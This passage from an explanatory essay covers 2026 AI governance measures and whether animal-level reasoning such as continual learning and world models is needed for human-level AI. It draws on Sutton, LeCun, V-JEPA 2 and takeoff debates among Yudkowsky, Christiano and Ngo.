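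Governments chose voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure limits how capable a model may be.

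OpenAI and Anthropic continued to release advanced models despite their calls to slow down, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

On 30 November, Anthropic also announced that it had moved the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights first. Anthropic said it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the wait could get longer over time.

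Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) models how much time each measure might gain before AI systems can automate all AI research.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months |
| Anthropic's wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks |
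| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days (for dangerous capabilities in general) |

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, stresses that the estimates are very uncertain, and he thinks the last one is slightly too low. The six weeks gain so little in his model because Anthropic's other research continues. He also assumes the legal wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which is generous to the proposal.

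All these measures only slow progress, and Amodei doesn't claim more for them. He describes a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that progress would still seem fast. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had raised a similar possibility, an agreed limit on how fast the most advanced AI could improve each year. Such a limit would make machines take longer to reach a given level, but wouldn't prevent them from reaching it.

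One proposal from late 2026 would limit capability itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They suggest measuring this with perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 2^(average surprise per fragment, in bits)

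If a model gives the correct next fragment a probability of one in eight each time, its surprise is 3 bits and its perplexity is 8. A better predictor scores lower on both.

Like any single score, perplexity can hide uneven abilities. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at proofs without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity also doesn't measure how many copies of the model someone runs, or how fast they run.

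OpenAI had not set a figure for its limit, which would be above human level in any case. The essay assumes that superintelligence will be smarter than people, and its question is by how much. Altman expects the limit to rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

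## Why do some researchers see animal-level reasoning as the missing breakthrough?

Altman's proposal assumes that machines will soon be smarter than people, but some well-known researchers think today's machines lack something squirrels have and won't reach human level without it. Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that researchers who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, because language is only "a small veneer on the surface". Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, who led AI research at Meta for years, wrote in 2023 that AI would have to reach the level of a cat and a dog before that of a person.

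Such remarks may mean that AI can reach human level only by first gaining an animal's abilities. They may instead mean that a machine with those abilities would be a major advance, whatever the best way to human level turns out to be. Evidence can count against the first claim without weakening the second.

### Iguanas, insects and rats

The idea is much older than language models. In the 1970s, most AI programs imitated one slice of human ability, such as playing chess or answering questions about a short story. In *Why Not the Whole Iguana?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978) suggested modelling a whole creature with simpler abilities instead, even an invented one such as a three-wheeled Martian iguana. A whole creature has to see, choose and act for itself, so its modellers can't leave out the hard parts, as chess programmers do when they give the program a tidy description of the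 board.

Dennett (1995), in *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, gave another reason for building simple creatures. It is much easier to predict how a machine will behave if you built its insides than to infer the insides of a sealed box from its behaviour. This is advice about method, and it would be good even if researchers could reach human-level AI some other way.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued that language, reason and expert knowledge are "all rather simple" once a creature can move around and sense its surroundings well enough to survive. His evidence was the timeline of evolution. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) dates the first single-celled life to 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates to 550 million years ago, the immediate predecessors of the great apes to 18 million years ago, and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. By those dates, everything that separates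 people from the predecessors of the apes developed in about 3% of the time since the first vertebrates. Brooks concluded that moving and sensing took longer to evolve because they were harder.

Brooks saw that the same dates could support the opposite advice. If evolution sped up once it had symbols, symbols may be the key invention, and AI researchers could skip the slow early stages and start with them. He answered that robots built on symbols performed worse than robots like his own. In 1990 that was fair evidence about robots but weaker evidence about systems that handle only text, and language models have since made a lot of progress by starting with symbols. The time evolution took is also a doubtful measure of difficulty. Evolution doesn't work towards language, and may have taken so long because few animals would have benefited from it.

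Brooks never tested his own order of steps. Bryson, who worked in his laboratory as a student, writes in *The attentional spotlight* (2006) that he had meant to build insects, then an iguana, then a cat and, if the cat went well, possibly a human. In 1992 he decided that he had only one more major fight left in him and went straight from insects to a human, a robot called Cog that he modelled on a two-year-old. The team found that perception needs a great deal of stored knowledge, more than Brooks's designs had room for, and Cog fell far short of their hopes for testing Dennett's ideas about consciousness. Cog's troubles fit Brooks's original advice to build simpler animals first, but they don't show that the longer route would have worked.

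The AI entrepreneur Peter Voss wanted to start with animal-level thinking, without robots. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) described a continuum from fixed responses, through the flexibility of a dog, to human learning. He cited genetics, the evolutionary timetable and developmental psychology to argue that human thought needs only modest structural improvements on an animal's. He therefore considered language, formal logic and robotics "a costly sideshow" until a machine could form concepts as robustly as an ape or a young child. His prototype ran on one ordinary computer, and he planned to test it in two-dimensional virtual worlds, where it would explore a maze or watch over a building. But a small genetic difference may produce a large difference in what a brain can do, and machines have learned to use language well without first passing through the animal-level stage.

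In April 2016, a month after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, set the goal of an AI that can do everything a rat can do. The forum post *Deepmind Plans for Rat-Level AI* took this to be a short-term goal, judging by his tone, and suggested that success within a couple of years would help show that general intelligence needs no undiscovered ingredient. DeepMind's best-known work since then has been on protein structures and language models. In 2025, Patel remarked to Sutton that all mammals keep learning throughout life and that AI systems don't, so AI had evidently still not reached the level of a rat.

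### What a squirrel does that a language model doesn't

Sutton's main complaint is that developers train a language model, fix its weights (its parameters) and release it, and ordinary use doesn't change them. A squirrel has no separate training phase. Researchers call the ability to keep learning during use "continual learning", a phrase Sutton finds odd. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he says that nobody would have needed the word "continual" before people got used to learning that stops.

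Khurram Javed, his former student, gives a human example in the same interview. People who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are, can't walk at first. Over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Their brains replace knowledge about their bodies that was correct for decades but no longer is.

A few companies do update released models. Javed accepts that Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has done so for its code-completion tool. But as he understands it, Cursor pools data from many users and then makes one update for all of them, so a single user can't teach their own copy something specific in the way they might teach a dog.

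Sutton also thinks that language models predict what a person would say, not the consequences of their own actions. Patel objected that a model does predict what comes next when it predicts the next fragment of text and learns from the error. Sutton replied that the next fragment is the model's own action, not the world's response to it. When asked, a model can guess how a user will respond, but it doesn't change if the guess is wrong.

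Sutton is right about a released model, whose weights don't change, but his argument is weaker for models in training. Much of the text they learn from records both sides of a conversation, or an experiment and its result, so they do learn to predict replies and results. Reinforcement learning on code also teaches them from consequences, although it covers only what a computer can check and stops when training ends.

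An agent that can predict the results of several actions can plan by choosing among them before trying any. Sutton's example is a squirrel that gets into a bird feeder by finding new ways to jump and climb, whatever obstacles the feeder's owner puts in the way. A squirrel must also be sample-efficient, meaning that it learns from little experience, because it would not survive thousands of bad falls while learning to leap.

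### Learning to predict from video

LeCun's remedy is a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including the results of one's own actions. Brooks did not want robots to rely on such a model. His slogan was that the world is its own best model, so a robot should keep looking at it. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun asked for systems that learn world models from their senses, have a consistent memory, plan towards an objective and reason. He calls this advanced machine intelligence because he thinks human intelligence is too specialised to be called "general". He left Meta at the end of 2025 and started a company to continue this work. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) reports that he still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

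The programme's clearest result so far is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. The letters stand for "video" and "joint-embedding predictive architecture". The system first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, without labels and without taking any actions. Training hides part of a clip. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and another network, the predictor, guesses the embedding of the hidden part. If x is the visible part and y the hidden part, training reduces

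error = | predictor(encoder(x)) − encoder′(y) |

where encoder′ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly.

The system predicts a summary because much of what a camera records is unpredictable. When a car passes a tree, a model that had to reproduce every pixel would use much of its capacity on the fluttering leaves. A summary can leave them out and keep the car. But when the targets are summaries, the encoder could give every clip the same one, making the predictions perfect but useless. Taking the targets from the slow copy, which training doesn't adjust directly, helps prevent this.

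Meta's researchers then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms. It learned how the summary would change after a particular arm movement. A user supplies a photograph of the desired result, such as a cup in a new position. The system tries out many short sequences of movements in its model and finds the one whose predicted summary is closest to the summary of the photograph. It makes the first movement, looks again and repeats the process.

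The researchers installed the system on robot arms in two laboratories where they had collected no data. The arms picked up objects and put them down in the right place, without any training or reward for that task. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% with unfamiliar objects. In a separate test on kitchen videos, V-JEPA 2's five guesses for the next action included the right one 39.7% of the time, the best result until then.

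V-JEPA 2 plans with a model it learned for itself, but it still falls far short of a cat. A person has to give it a picture of its goal, it plans only a few movements ahead, and it stops learning after training, as a language model does. It also isn't very sample-efficient overall. A child who is awake for eleven hours a day has had about 16,000 waking hours by the age of four, and V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than sixty times as many hours of video. Its 62 hours of training with robots is impressively little, but that was in addition to the video.

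### Oak and the big world

Sutton wants the agent to learn from its own actions from the start. He and Javed begin with what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it. One reason is that it contains other agents. Two of the largest AI systems could not model each other completely, because they are equally complex. An agent's knowledge is therefore always a rough approximation, and an approximation that suits one part of the world will be wrong for another.

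A hypothetical robot squirrel can store only one number, the nuts it expects to find in an hour. It alternates between two woods, one with 10 nuts an hour and the other with 2, and stays 100 hours on each visit. If it always expects 6, it is wrong by 4 every hour, or by 400 over a visit. If it keeps learning and halves its error each hour, it is wrong by 8 just after each move, then by 4, then by 2, for a total of about 16 over the visit. A robot with a little more memory could store a number for each wood and stop learning, but the hypothesis is that the world will always contain more situations than an agent can store.

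This is why Sutton calls it "a big mistake" to rely on synthetic data, which programs generate to supplement what people have written. He argues that any such program describes a tiny world and gets it partly wrong. Javed adds that people have to decide what goes into it. An engineer who wanted a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, would have to understand the problem before generating useful data. When an interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, Javed replied that their engineers must keep comparing the simulation with real roads and fixing it. He accepts the use of simulators but wants the agent to build and fix its own.

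Sutton's design for such an agent is Oak, short for "options and knowledge", and he and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build it. An option is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, such as climbing until you reach a branch. As Sutton set it out in a 2025 talk, the agent does the following, all at the same time and for as long as it runs:

1. It builds features, such as "on a branch", out of what it senses.
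2. It sets itself the task of bringing about the features that seem to matter.
3. For each task it learns an option by trial and error.
4. It learns to predict where each option leads and how much reward it brings along the way.
5. It plans with those predictions, and keeps the features that turn out to be useful.

Nobody tells the agent which concepts to have. If it succeeds, its options give it the advantage in planning that large-scale concepts bring.

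Oak depends on a network that can learn from each moment as it comes. Ordinary networks do this badly. An update that fits the newest example tends to damage what the network learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says it is "totally curable". In the simplest form of training, each weight w changes in proportion to a gradient g, which measures how the error depends on that weight, and all the weights share one step size, α:

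w ← w − α·g

Sutton would give every weight its own step size and have the network learn the step sizes too. A weight that holds settled knowledge might end up with a step size of 0.0001 and a newer one with 0.1, so the same gradient moves the old weight a thousand times less.

His other remedy is continual backprop, an algorithm that his group published in *Nature*. Networks start with random weights, and training gradually uses up that variety until little is left for learning anything new. Continual backprop keeps adding units with random weights, and ordinary training then shows which of them are useful.

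The remedies partly exist, but no one has built the agent. Continual learning in deep networks is only step two of the twelve in Sutton's 2022 Alberta Plan, and the second half of the plan is about finding the right abstractions. Sutton hopes to combine the two remedies into a much better method within a couple of years. Javed doubts that developers could apply them to an existing language model, because the network has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. He also expects results to get worse before they get better, which he thinks is why the large companies won't try.

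Oak Lab's target is a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, as a brain does. Javed admits that this is impossible today, because holding that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton's estimate assumes that efficiency doubles every 18 months, which would improve it by a factor of about 100 in ten years. A machine that needs 2,000 watts now would then need 20. If each doubling took two and a half years, the factor would be only 16, and the machine would need 125 watts.

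In the 2026 interview, Sutton claims that nobody in the field has yet built a machine that learns a model of the world and then plans with it. He suspects there may be a counterexample, and V-JEPA 2 is one. Javed then narrows the claim to models built from abstractions the machine discovered itself, and that version is harder to fault. Predicting a robot arm's next movement is very different from predicting the consequences of flying to another city.

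### Learning within the context

Critics of Sutton can reply that language models do learn during use, although their weights don't change. Patel describes a model that identifies an error in its approach to a mathematics problem and starts again with a different one. The failed attempt remains in the model's context, the text it uses to produce its next output, and affects the next attempt. Assistants can also save notes about a user and read them months later.

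Javed grants that some learning can take this form, and that a person's brain also has both a changing state and changing connections. But he thinks the weights must be able to change too. Sutton points to all the new concepts a network forms as its weights change during training, and asks why that should happen only once.

For many purposes, notes are enough. A notebook would solve the problem of the nuts in the two woods, and a model that reads "this client dislikes tables" can leave out tables as reliably as if the preference were in its weights. Notes work less well for skills that nobody can put into words, such as walking by sight. They also have to use concepts that the model already has, which resembles Ruthenis's complaint that models can fill slots but not build new ones. The big world hypothesis shows that a limited agent in a changing world should keep learning, but not that the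 learning has to happen in its weights. Experiments will have to show how far context and notes can go.

### Mathematics came first

Language models are a problem for the view that AI must first acquire an animal's abilities. Patel raised this objection with Sutton in 2025, when models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Models have since progressed to research-level problems without learning to do what a cat does.

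Sutton replied that mathematics is different because its rules are given, so a machine can work out the consequences of a step, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned." He and Patel both saw the case as an example of Moravec's paradox. The reply explains well enough why proofs came early. But accepting it means giving up the general claim that higher abilities rest on lower ones, since mathematics is among the highest human abilities.

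LeCun's order of cat, dog and person can still hold despite this, but only in a weaker sense. A typical adult can find the way around a strange house and learn from a fall. A machine that can't do what a cat does in such cases isn't at human level, however many theorems it proves. But that almost follows from the definition of human level. It doesn't show that developers have to build a separate cat-level machine first, or that a language model is the wrong starting point, since they could add the missing abilities to a language model last.

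Patel asked Sutton why a system couldn't begin with human knowledge and then learn from experience. Sutton answered with the argument of his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, that AI methods built on human knowledge have always lost in the end to methods that improve with more computation. He sees no reason in principle why the combination shouldn't work, but says that in practice researchers get attached to the human knowledge and are overtaken.

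That prediction about which approach will win leaves open whether the other could also succeed. Both approaches worked in Go. AlphaGo began by studying human games and beat Lee Sedol, and AlphaZero later did better without human games. If AI follows the same course, a language model that has learned to learn might reach human level first, and something closer to Oak might then surpass it.

### How much does language add?

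LeCun says only that cat-level AI comes before human-level AI. Sutton goes further and thinks that once researchers understand a squirrel's intelligence, they will have little left to explain about human intelligence.

Patel's counterexample came from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. A person in the Arctic can't work out alone how to hunt a seal, because there are too many steps, from making bait to preparing the meat so that it isn't poisonous. Each generation has to learn them by imitating its elders. Sutton agreed with this description but still considered imitation a small addition to trial and error and prediction. By 2026 he was more generous, telling Sequoia Capital that the fluent use of language might be 20% or a quarter of intelligence, though neither figure comes from a measurement.

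Javed suggests a thought experiment about people who lived a thousand years ago. If they came into contact with modern culture, they could presumably learn modern skills, so most of the difference between them and us is accumulated knowledge. That seems right, but it helps Sutton's case less than it may appear to, because a squirrel exposed to the same culture would not learn those skills. Squirrels lack whatever lets people take in a culture, so a complete theory of squirrels might not explain that ability.

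Dennett agreed with Sutton about where to start but disagreed about this. In *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, Dennett (1989) described language as a recent technology grafted onto much older cognitive systems, and advised modellers to begin with a mind that could get a hungry chimpanzee through the day. But he thought that language, logic, writing and map-making might work on principles found in no other animal's mind. He observed that some animals plainly think that a lion wants to eat them, but that there is no reason to suppose they could think that they want to eat the lion. Anyone who understands the first sentence can understand the second, and Dennett thought that this ability comes from language. He may have been wrong about where it comes from, but if animals lack it, getting from animal-level to human-level reasoning would take more than adding a veneer.

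### What a squirrel inherits

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador questions whether animals are such good learners. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he argues that most animal behaviour comes from inherited structure rather than clever learning during the animal's life. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, a foal can walk within hours of birth, and a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months. If evolution supplied most of that ability, a fair comparison between the squirrel and a network trained from random numbers would count the experience of the squirrel's ancestors as well as its own few months of practice.

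Zador also points out that a genome is far too small to list the connections in a large brain. A human genome has about three billion letters, which carry two bits each, or six billion bits in all. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of the targets of 100 trillion connections would need

36 × 10¹⁴ = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits,

which is 600,000 times as many. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain, and Zador suspects that these rules are a large part of what makes animals learn so quickly.

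Whatever a mammal inherits fits into less than a gigabyte, so the starting point of a good learner may be compact. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find it, and nobody knows how long engineers would need. Sutton could accept nearly all of this. He says that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and he expects people to copy trained robots so that each new one doesn't have to learn from scratch. However, if much of the squirrel's learning speed comes from what it had at birth, he can't use that speed as evidence for his algorithms.

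### Animals and ghosts

Andrej Karpathy responded to Sutton's interview with a short essay, *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). Like Zador, he notes that animals are far from blank at birth, and gives the example of a zebra, which can run soon after it is born. Evolution prepares the zebra, and he thinks training on internet text prepares a language model in a cruder way, by giving the network a useful starting point that nobody knows how to produce otherwise. But the result is a different kind of mind. A language model has no body to keep alive and learns from what people have written, so Karpathy compares it to a ghost of humanity. He leaves open whether developers will gradually make language models more like animals or less like them. The models may not need to resemble animals to work well, just as aeroplanes fly without being birds.

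If Karpathy is right, there is more than one kind of mind to build, and machines don't have to gain their abilities in a single order. This fits the strange mixture of strengths and weaknesses that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe. It also counts heavily against the claim that machines must pass through animal-level reasoning to become very capable, and their success in mathematics has already shown that they don't have to.

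Animal-level reasoning could still be valuable. An aeroplane can cross an ocean, but a person who needs a machine to land on a twig still has to learn from birds. Language models learn from a written record that people made, which contains little about how to climb a particular tree and nothing about events that haven't happened yet. A machine that learned as a squirrel does, from its own senses and without anyone's examples, could keep learning things that aren't in that record.

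## What would an animal-level machine be useful for, and what might follow from building one?

A machine that learned from its own senses would suit work that nobody can fully specify in advance. Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, argued in 2005 for "habile" (skilful) systems, general-purpose machines that people can teach to do a wide range of such work, much as an employer trains a new worker.

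In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, Nilsson proposed measuring machines' progress by the share of human jobs they can do acceptably. He took his examples from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs. Engineers could in principle build a separate machine for each job, but they would then have to design another for every new job instead of teaching that job to a habile system.

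*Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), a set of lecture slides, also includes a chart, credited to Peter Hart, that plots AI's progress by the age of the person whose abilities a machine could match. The age falls from 40 (a diagnostician) in about 1970 to 20 (a hot-rod driver) in 2005, and then to ten at an unknown date. Continuing the line would lead to a toddler and perhaps a dog.

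### Jobs for a machine like a dog or a rat

Nilsson's sample of 22 jobs includes proofreaders, paralegals and financial examiners, who work mostly with text, which language models already handle well. It also includes dishwashers, hand packers, roofers' helpers and nursery workers, who spend most of the day handling objects whose positions vary. They have to judge how an object will move, recover when it slips, and improve with practice. Dogs and rats can do all of this in their own activities without language.

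Most of these jobs also require some knowledge that no animal has. A hotel cleaner has to know that a crumpled receipt on the floor is rubbish but a folded one on the desk may not be. In 2007, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that engineers would never build a robot that could make coffee in an unfamiliar home, according to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013). Much of the difficulty is in finding and handling things, but the robot must also know what coffee is and where people tend to keep it.

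A language model could supply that knowledge, so an animal-level machine would be more useful now than in 2005, when engineers had no comparable source of knowledge to pair it with.

Some machines may not need even a rat's abilities. James Marshall of the company Opteran, who has studied bee brains, thinks a bee can do many of the things people want from autonomous cars and drones, such as navigating and avoiding collisions (Fortune, 2022). He also thinks AI would have progressed faster if researchers had paid more attention to simple brains. But if a bee's abilities are enough for a drone, that is a reason to build good navigation systems and only weak evidence that general reasoning would be valuable.

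### Robots as working animals

Kate Darling, a researcher at MIT's Media Lab, thinks people are wrong to compare robots with humans. She told the radio programme Science Friday that this comparison leads to stories about uprisings and mass replacement, although artificial intelligence is not like human intelligence at all. Her 2021 book, *The New Breed*, and a talk of the same name instead compare robots with the animals that people have used for work, weaponry and companionship. A horse was useful to a farmer because it was strong, and it did not have to understand farming.

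The economics of trade partly supports her. Suppose that in an hour a robot can weed ten rows of vegetables or write ten reports, while a person can weed one row or write five reports. The robot is better at both. If each spends half an hour on each task, together they produce 5.5 rows and 7.5 reports. If the person only writes and the robot spends 70% of the hour weeding and the rest writing, they produce 7 rows and 8 reports. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it depends on the robot's lead being larger in one task than in the other. Foresight Institute therefore suggests building robots whose minds are unlike ours, so that people and robots still gain from working together after the robots become better at everything.

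But the person may not be able to live on the wage. The same article quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who notes that technologists find it plausible that machines will eventually do almost all jobs for less than it costs to keep a person alive.

Darling's comparison also leaves out a difference in how skills spread. A trainer has to teach every dog separately, and the dog's skills die with it. If a robot takes 1,000 hours to train, its owner can copy the result into 10,000 others, whereas training that many dogs for 1,000 hours each would take ten million hours. Horses never multiplied that quickly, so a good animal-level machine would probably spread faster than the history of working animals suggests.

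### How far robots still have to go

Robots that use general-purpose models can already do simple tasks in places they have not seen. Meta's V-JEPA 2 succeeded 65% to 80% of the time with unfamiliar objects, but each attempt was a single task, and the robot was given a photograph of the goal. Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen takes a series of such tasks, and one failure can make the whole series fail.

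Suppose a chore has ten steps and each succeeds independently with probability p. Without a second attempt, the chance of finishing is p¹⁰. If the robot notices each failure and can try that step once more, a step fails only when both attempts do, so the chance becomes

(1 − (1 − p)²)¹⁰

| Success at each step | Chance of finishing without retries | Chance of finishing with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
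| 65% | 1.3% | 27% |
| 80% | 11% | 66% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

An 80% success rate on each step looks respectable in a laboratory but would leave most chores unfinished. Noticing a mistake and trying again helps a great deal, and animals are good at this. A squirrel that misjudges a branch usually grabs another one. But a robot can't retry a step after breaking the only cup, and in a kitchen one mistake often makes the next step harder. The owner also has to clean up after the failures, so even a robot that finishes 90% of its chores may not save much time.

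### The case for specialised machines

By the time anyone builds an animal-level machine, other machines may already do most of the work it could do. A dishwasher can't recognise a plate and doesn't need to, because it sprays everything inside a closed box. Factories similarly present each part to the robot in exactly the same position. If engineers can change the workplace to suit a simple machine, they have little reason to pay for one that adapts. Language models can do much of the office work, and Drexler's argument about all-purpose agents applies to the rest, since a general machine adds less when good tools already exist.

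This is convincing for factories but much less so for homes, farms and building sites, which people can't easily rebuild around a machine. A dishwasher, for example, still needs someone to load it. In Nilsson's sample, at least six of the 22 jobs consist largely of handling varied objects in places like these, including cleaning houses, repairing small engines and helping roofers. The sample doesn't show how many people do each job, but it suggests that the remaining market is substantial.

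The machine also wouldn't have to do a whole job to be worth buying. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, points out in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that people can fill in for whatever an AI system lacks, whereas an animal in the wild has to be good at everything it needs to survive. A robot that can carry roof tiles up a ladder but can't lay them reliably would still save a roofer a lot of climbing.

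### From a mouse to a person

An artificial mouse might matter more for what its builders could make next than for the work it did. Some people on AI forums argue that the builders could soon turn it into something as intelligent as a person. They use a distinction much like the one between capability and generality. Someone with a doctorate is more capable than a child but no more general, and perhaps people and mice differ in the same way. A mouse constantly predicts what it will sense next, acts in real time, and learns when a prediction fails. Its brain seems fairly similar in design to a human one, but much smaller. Developers have often made language models more capable by enlarging them without changing the basic design, and they could presumably do the same with a working artificial mouse.

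On this argument, a mouse-like machine also wouldn't be limited by the abilities of the people it imitates, because it would learn from the physical world instead of from text that people wrote. This is less of an advantage now that reinforcement learning has made language models better at mathematics than the people whose text they learned from. It still matters for questions where no program can check the answer but the answer can eventually be observed in the world.

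By Moravec's estimates, a human brain does the work of 10¹⁴ computer instructions per second and a mouse's brain 10¹¹, so a human-level machine would need 1,000 times the computing power of a mouse-level one. Running it would be affordable. An H100 chip that does 10¹⁵ useful operations per second would exceed Moravec's figure for a person. Matching Bostrom's upper estimate of 10¹⁷ would take 100 such chips, which cost about $3 million at 2025 prices.

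Training could take far more computation. The amount needed grows roughly with the size of the network times the amount of data, and developers usually give larger networks more data. If both grow by a factor of 1,000, training takes a million times as much computation. If an artificial mouse took 10²⁰ operations to train, the human-sized version would need 10²⁶, which is within reach of the largest AI companies. If the mouse took 10²⁴, the human-sized version would need 10³⁰, which no company could afford. How quickly a human-sized version could follow therefore depends on how much computation the first mouse took to train.

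The weakest premise is that a mouse's brain is only a small version of ours. Elephants have bigger brains than people but lack many of our abilities, so size alone can't explain the difference. Some of it must come from how the human brain develops and is organised, or from culture. Without those factors, a scaled-up mouse-level machine might only get better at what mice can already do.

### What separated people from chimpanzees

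Chimpanzees are a better test of how large the missing ingredient is because they are much closer to us. Human brains are only three or four times as large as theirs, and the two lineages separated a few million years ago. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes human thought as more widely applicable than a bee's or a beaver's. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but an engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.

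Yudkowsky thinks a small change in the brain produced this breadth. Natural selection changes a species by adding a modest number of genes, and the genes of our ape-like ancestors had been tested only in the life of an ape. Their descendants evolved to chip stone axes and outwit one another, yet much the same brains later managed nuclear engineering, which draws on physics, chemistry and metallurgy that no ancestor had needed. He infers that a fairly small improvement to an ape's mind can open up many subjects at once. AI developers might find a similar improvement, and their systems would then go from being as useful as an ape to being at least as useful as a person, with little in between.

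In a 2018 reply that Ngo quotes at length, Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, argued that chimpanzees did not evolve to make technology, do science or pass on knowledge. It is therefore no surprise that some simple change would make them much better at these things. Selection also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation, even when the group gains enormously. AI developers, by contrast, select directly for usefulness. They would notice and adopt simple improvements early, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly. An AI system at the chimpanzee stage would already be far more useful than a chimpanzee, because its developers would have built it for human work.

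The two disagree about whether the jump came from how minds work or from what evolution happened to favour. Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals have so little culture, and gives a rough probability that each is the most important:

- Evolution did not directly favour advanced cultural skills in these species (45%).
- The skills are of little use to an animal until its other abilities are close to human (40%).
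- The skills are too complex for such an animal to acquire (15%).

The first supports Christiano. The second would help Yudkowsky, because it means that even developers who aimed for culture from the start would see a sudden gain late in the process. Ngo supports it with work by Lewis and Laland on how reliably animals copy one another. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, and the skill dies out at the first failure, it lasts on average for

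1 / (1 − p) attempts.

If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds 90% of the time, the skill lasts 10 attempts on average, and at 95% it lasts 20. A small improvement in copying doubles how long a skill survives and gives people twice as much time to build on it. But one commenter objected that skills differ in difficulty. Catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so a species might cross the threshold for one skill at a time, and its culture would grow gradually. Ngo agreed that this was a good point and said his argument was not conclusive.

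The AI researcher Rohin Shah defended Christiano in the comments on Ngo's post with a hypothetical example. A student who has spent years on physics turns to abstract algebra and learns it much faster than a beginner would. A graph of the student's algebra alone would show a sudden jump, but only because the student had been working on something else. If the student had been aiming at algebra all along, progress would have looked steadier. Shah argues that evolution, similarly, was not selecting for culture or intelligence, whereas AI developers will be.

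In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope goes further and denies that we can learn anything from the human case about such a jump in AI. He rejects the analogy that evolution produced human learning, which then far outpaced evolution, so training might produce a faster learner inside an AI system.

Christiano's reply seems right about language models, but it is less reassuring about an artificial animal. Developers sold weak language models and improved them step by step, with no long period in which the models were as useless to an employer as a chimpanzee. Ngo mainly doubts that people will pursue every simple change that would make AI more useful, and he gives this only a 30% chance. He notes that the field once dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them. If Sutton and Javed are right that the large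 companies are neglecting continual learning because results would get worse before they got better, the field is making this kind of mistake now. Computing power has kept growing, so whoever made continual learning work could apply far more computing power at once, and the jump would be larger.

Culture may also be less of an obstacle for a machine than it was for an ape. Humans accumulated their knowledge over thousands of generations, but most of it is now written down. An animal-level machine would still need the ability to absorb that knowledge. Language models have much of this ability, at least for text, but nobody has shown that combining one with an animal-level learner would produce human-level understanding.

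### Comparing bees with machines

These arguments about scaling all assume that the size of a brain is some guide to how much computation a machine needs. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used that assumption to forecast when AI would transform society. She expected a transformative system to use roughly as much computation as a human brain. As support, she noted that computer vision programs were about as good as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation. Eleni Shor, posting as guicost, checked the claim about bees in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning* (2021).

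Shor looked at few-shot classification, in which a learner must sort new pictures after seeing only a few examples of each kind. The bee results came from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A bee entered a maze and saw a sample picture, then flew on and chose among four others, which showed a star-shaped flower, a circular flower, plant stems and a landscape. The picture that matched the sample led to sugar water. The bees had trained only on exact matches, in about 80 rewarded visits over three days. When the experimenters tested them with new pictures that matched the sample only in kind, the bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

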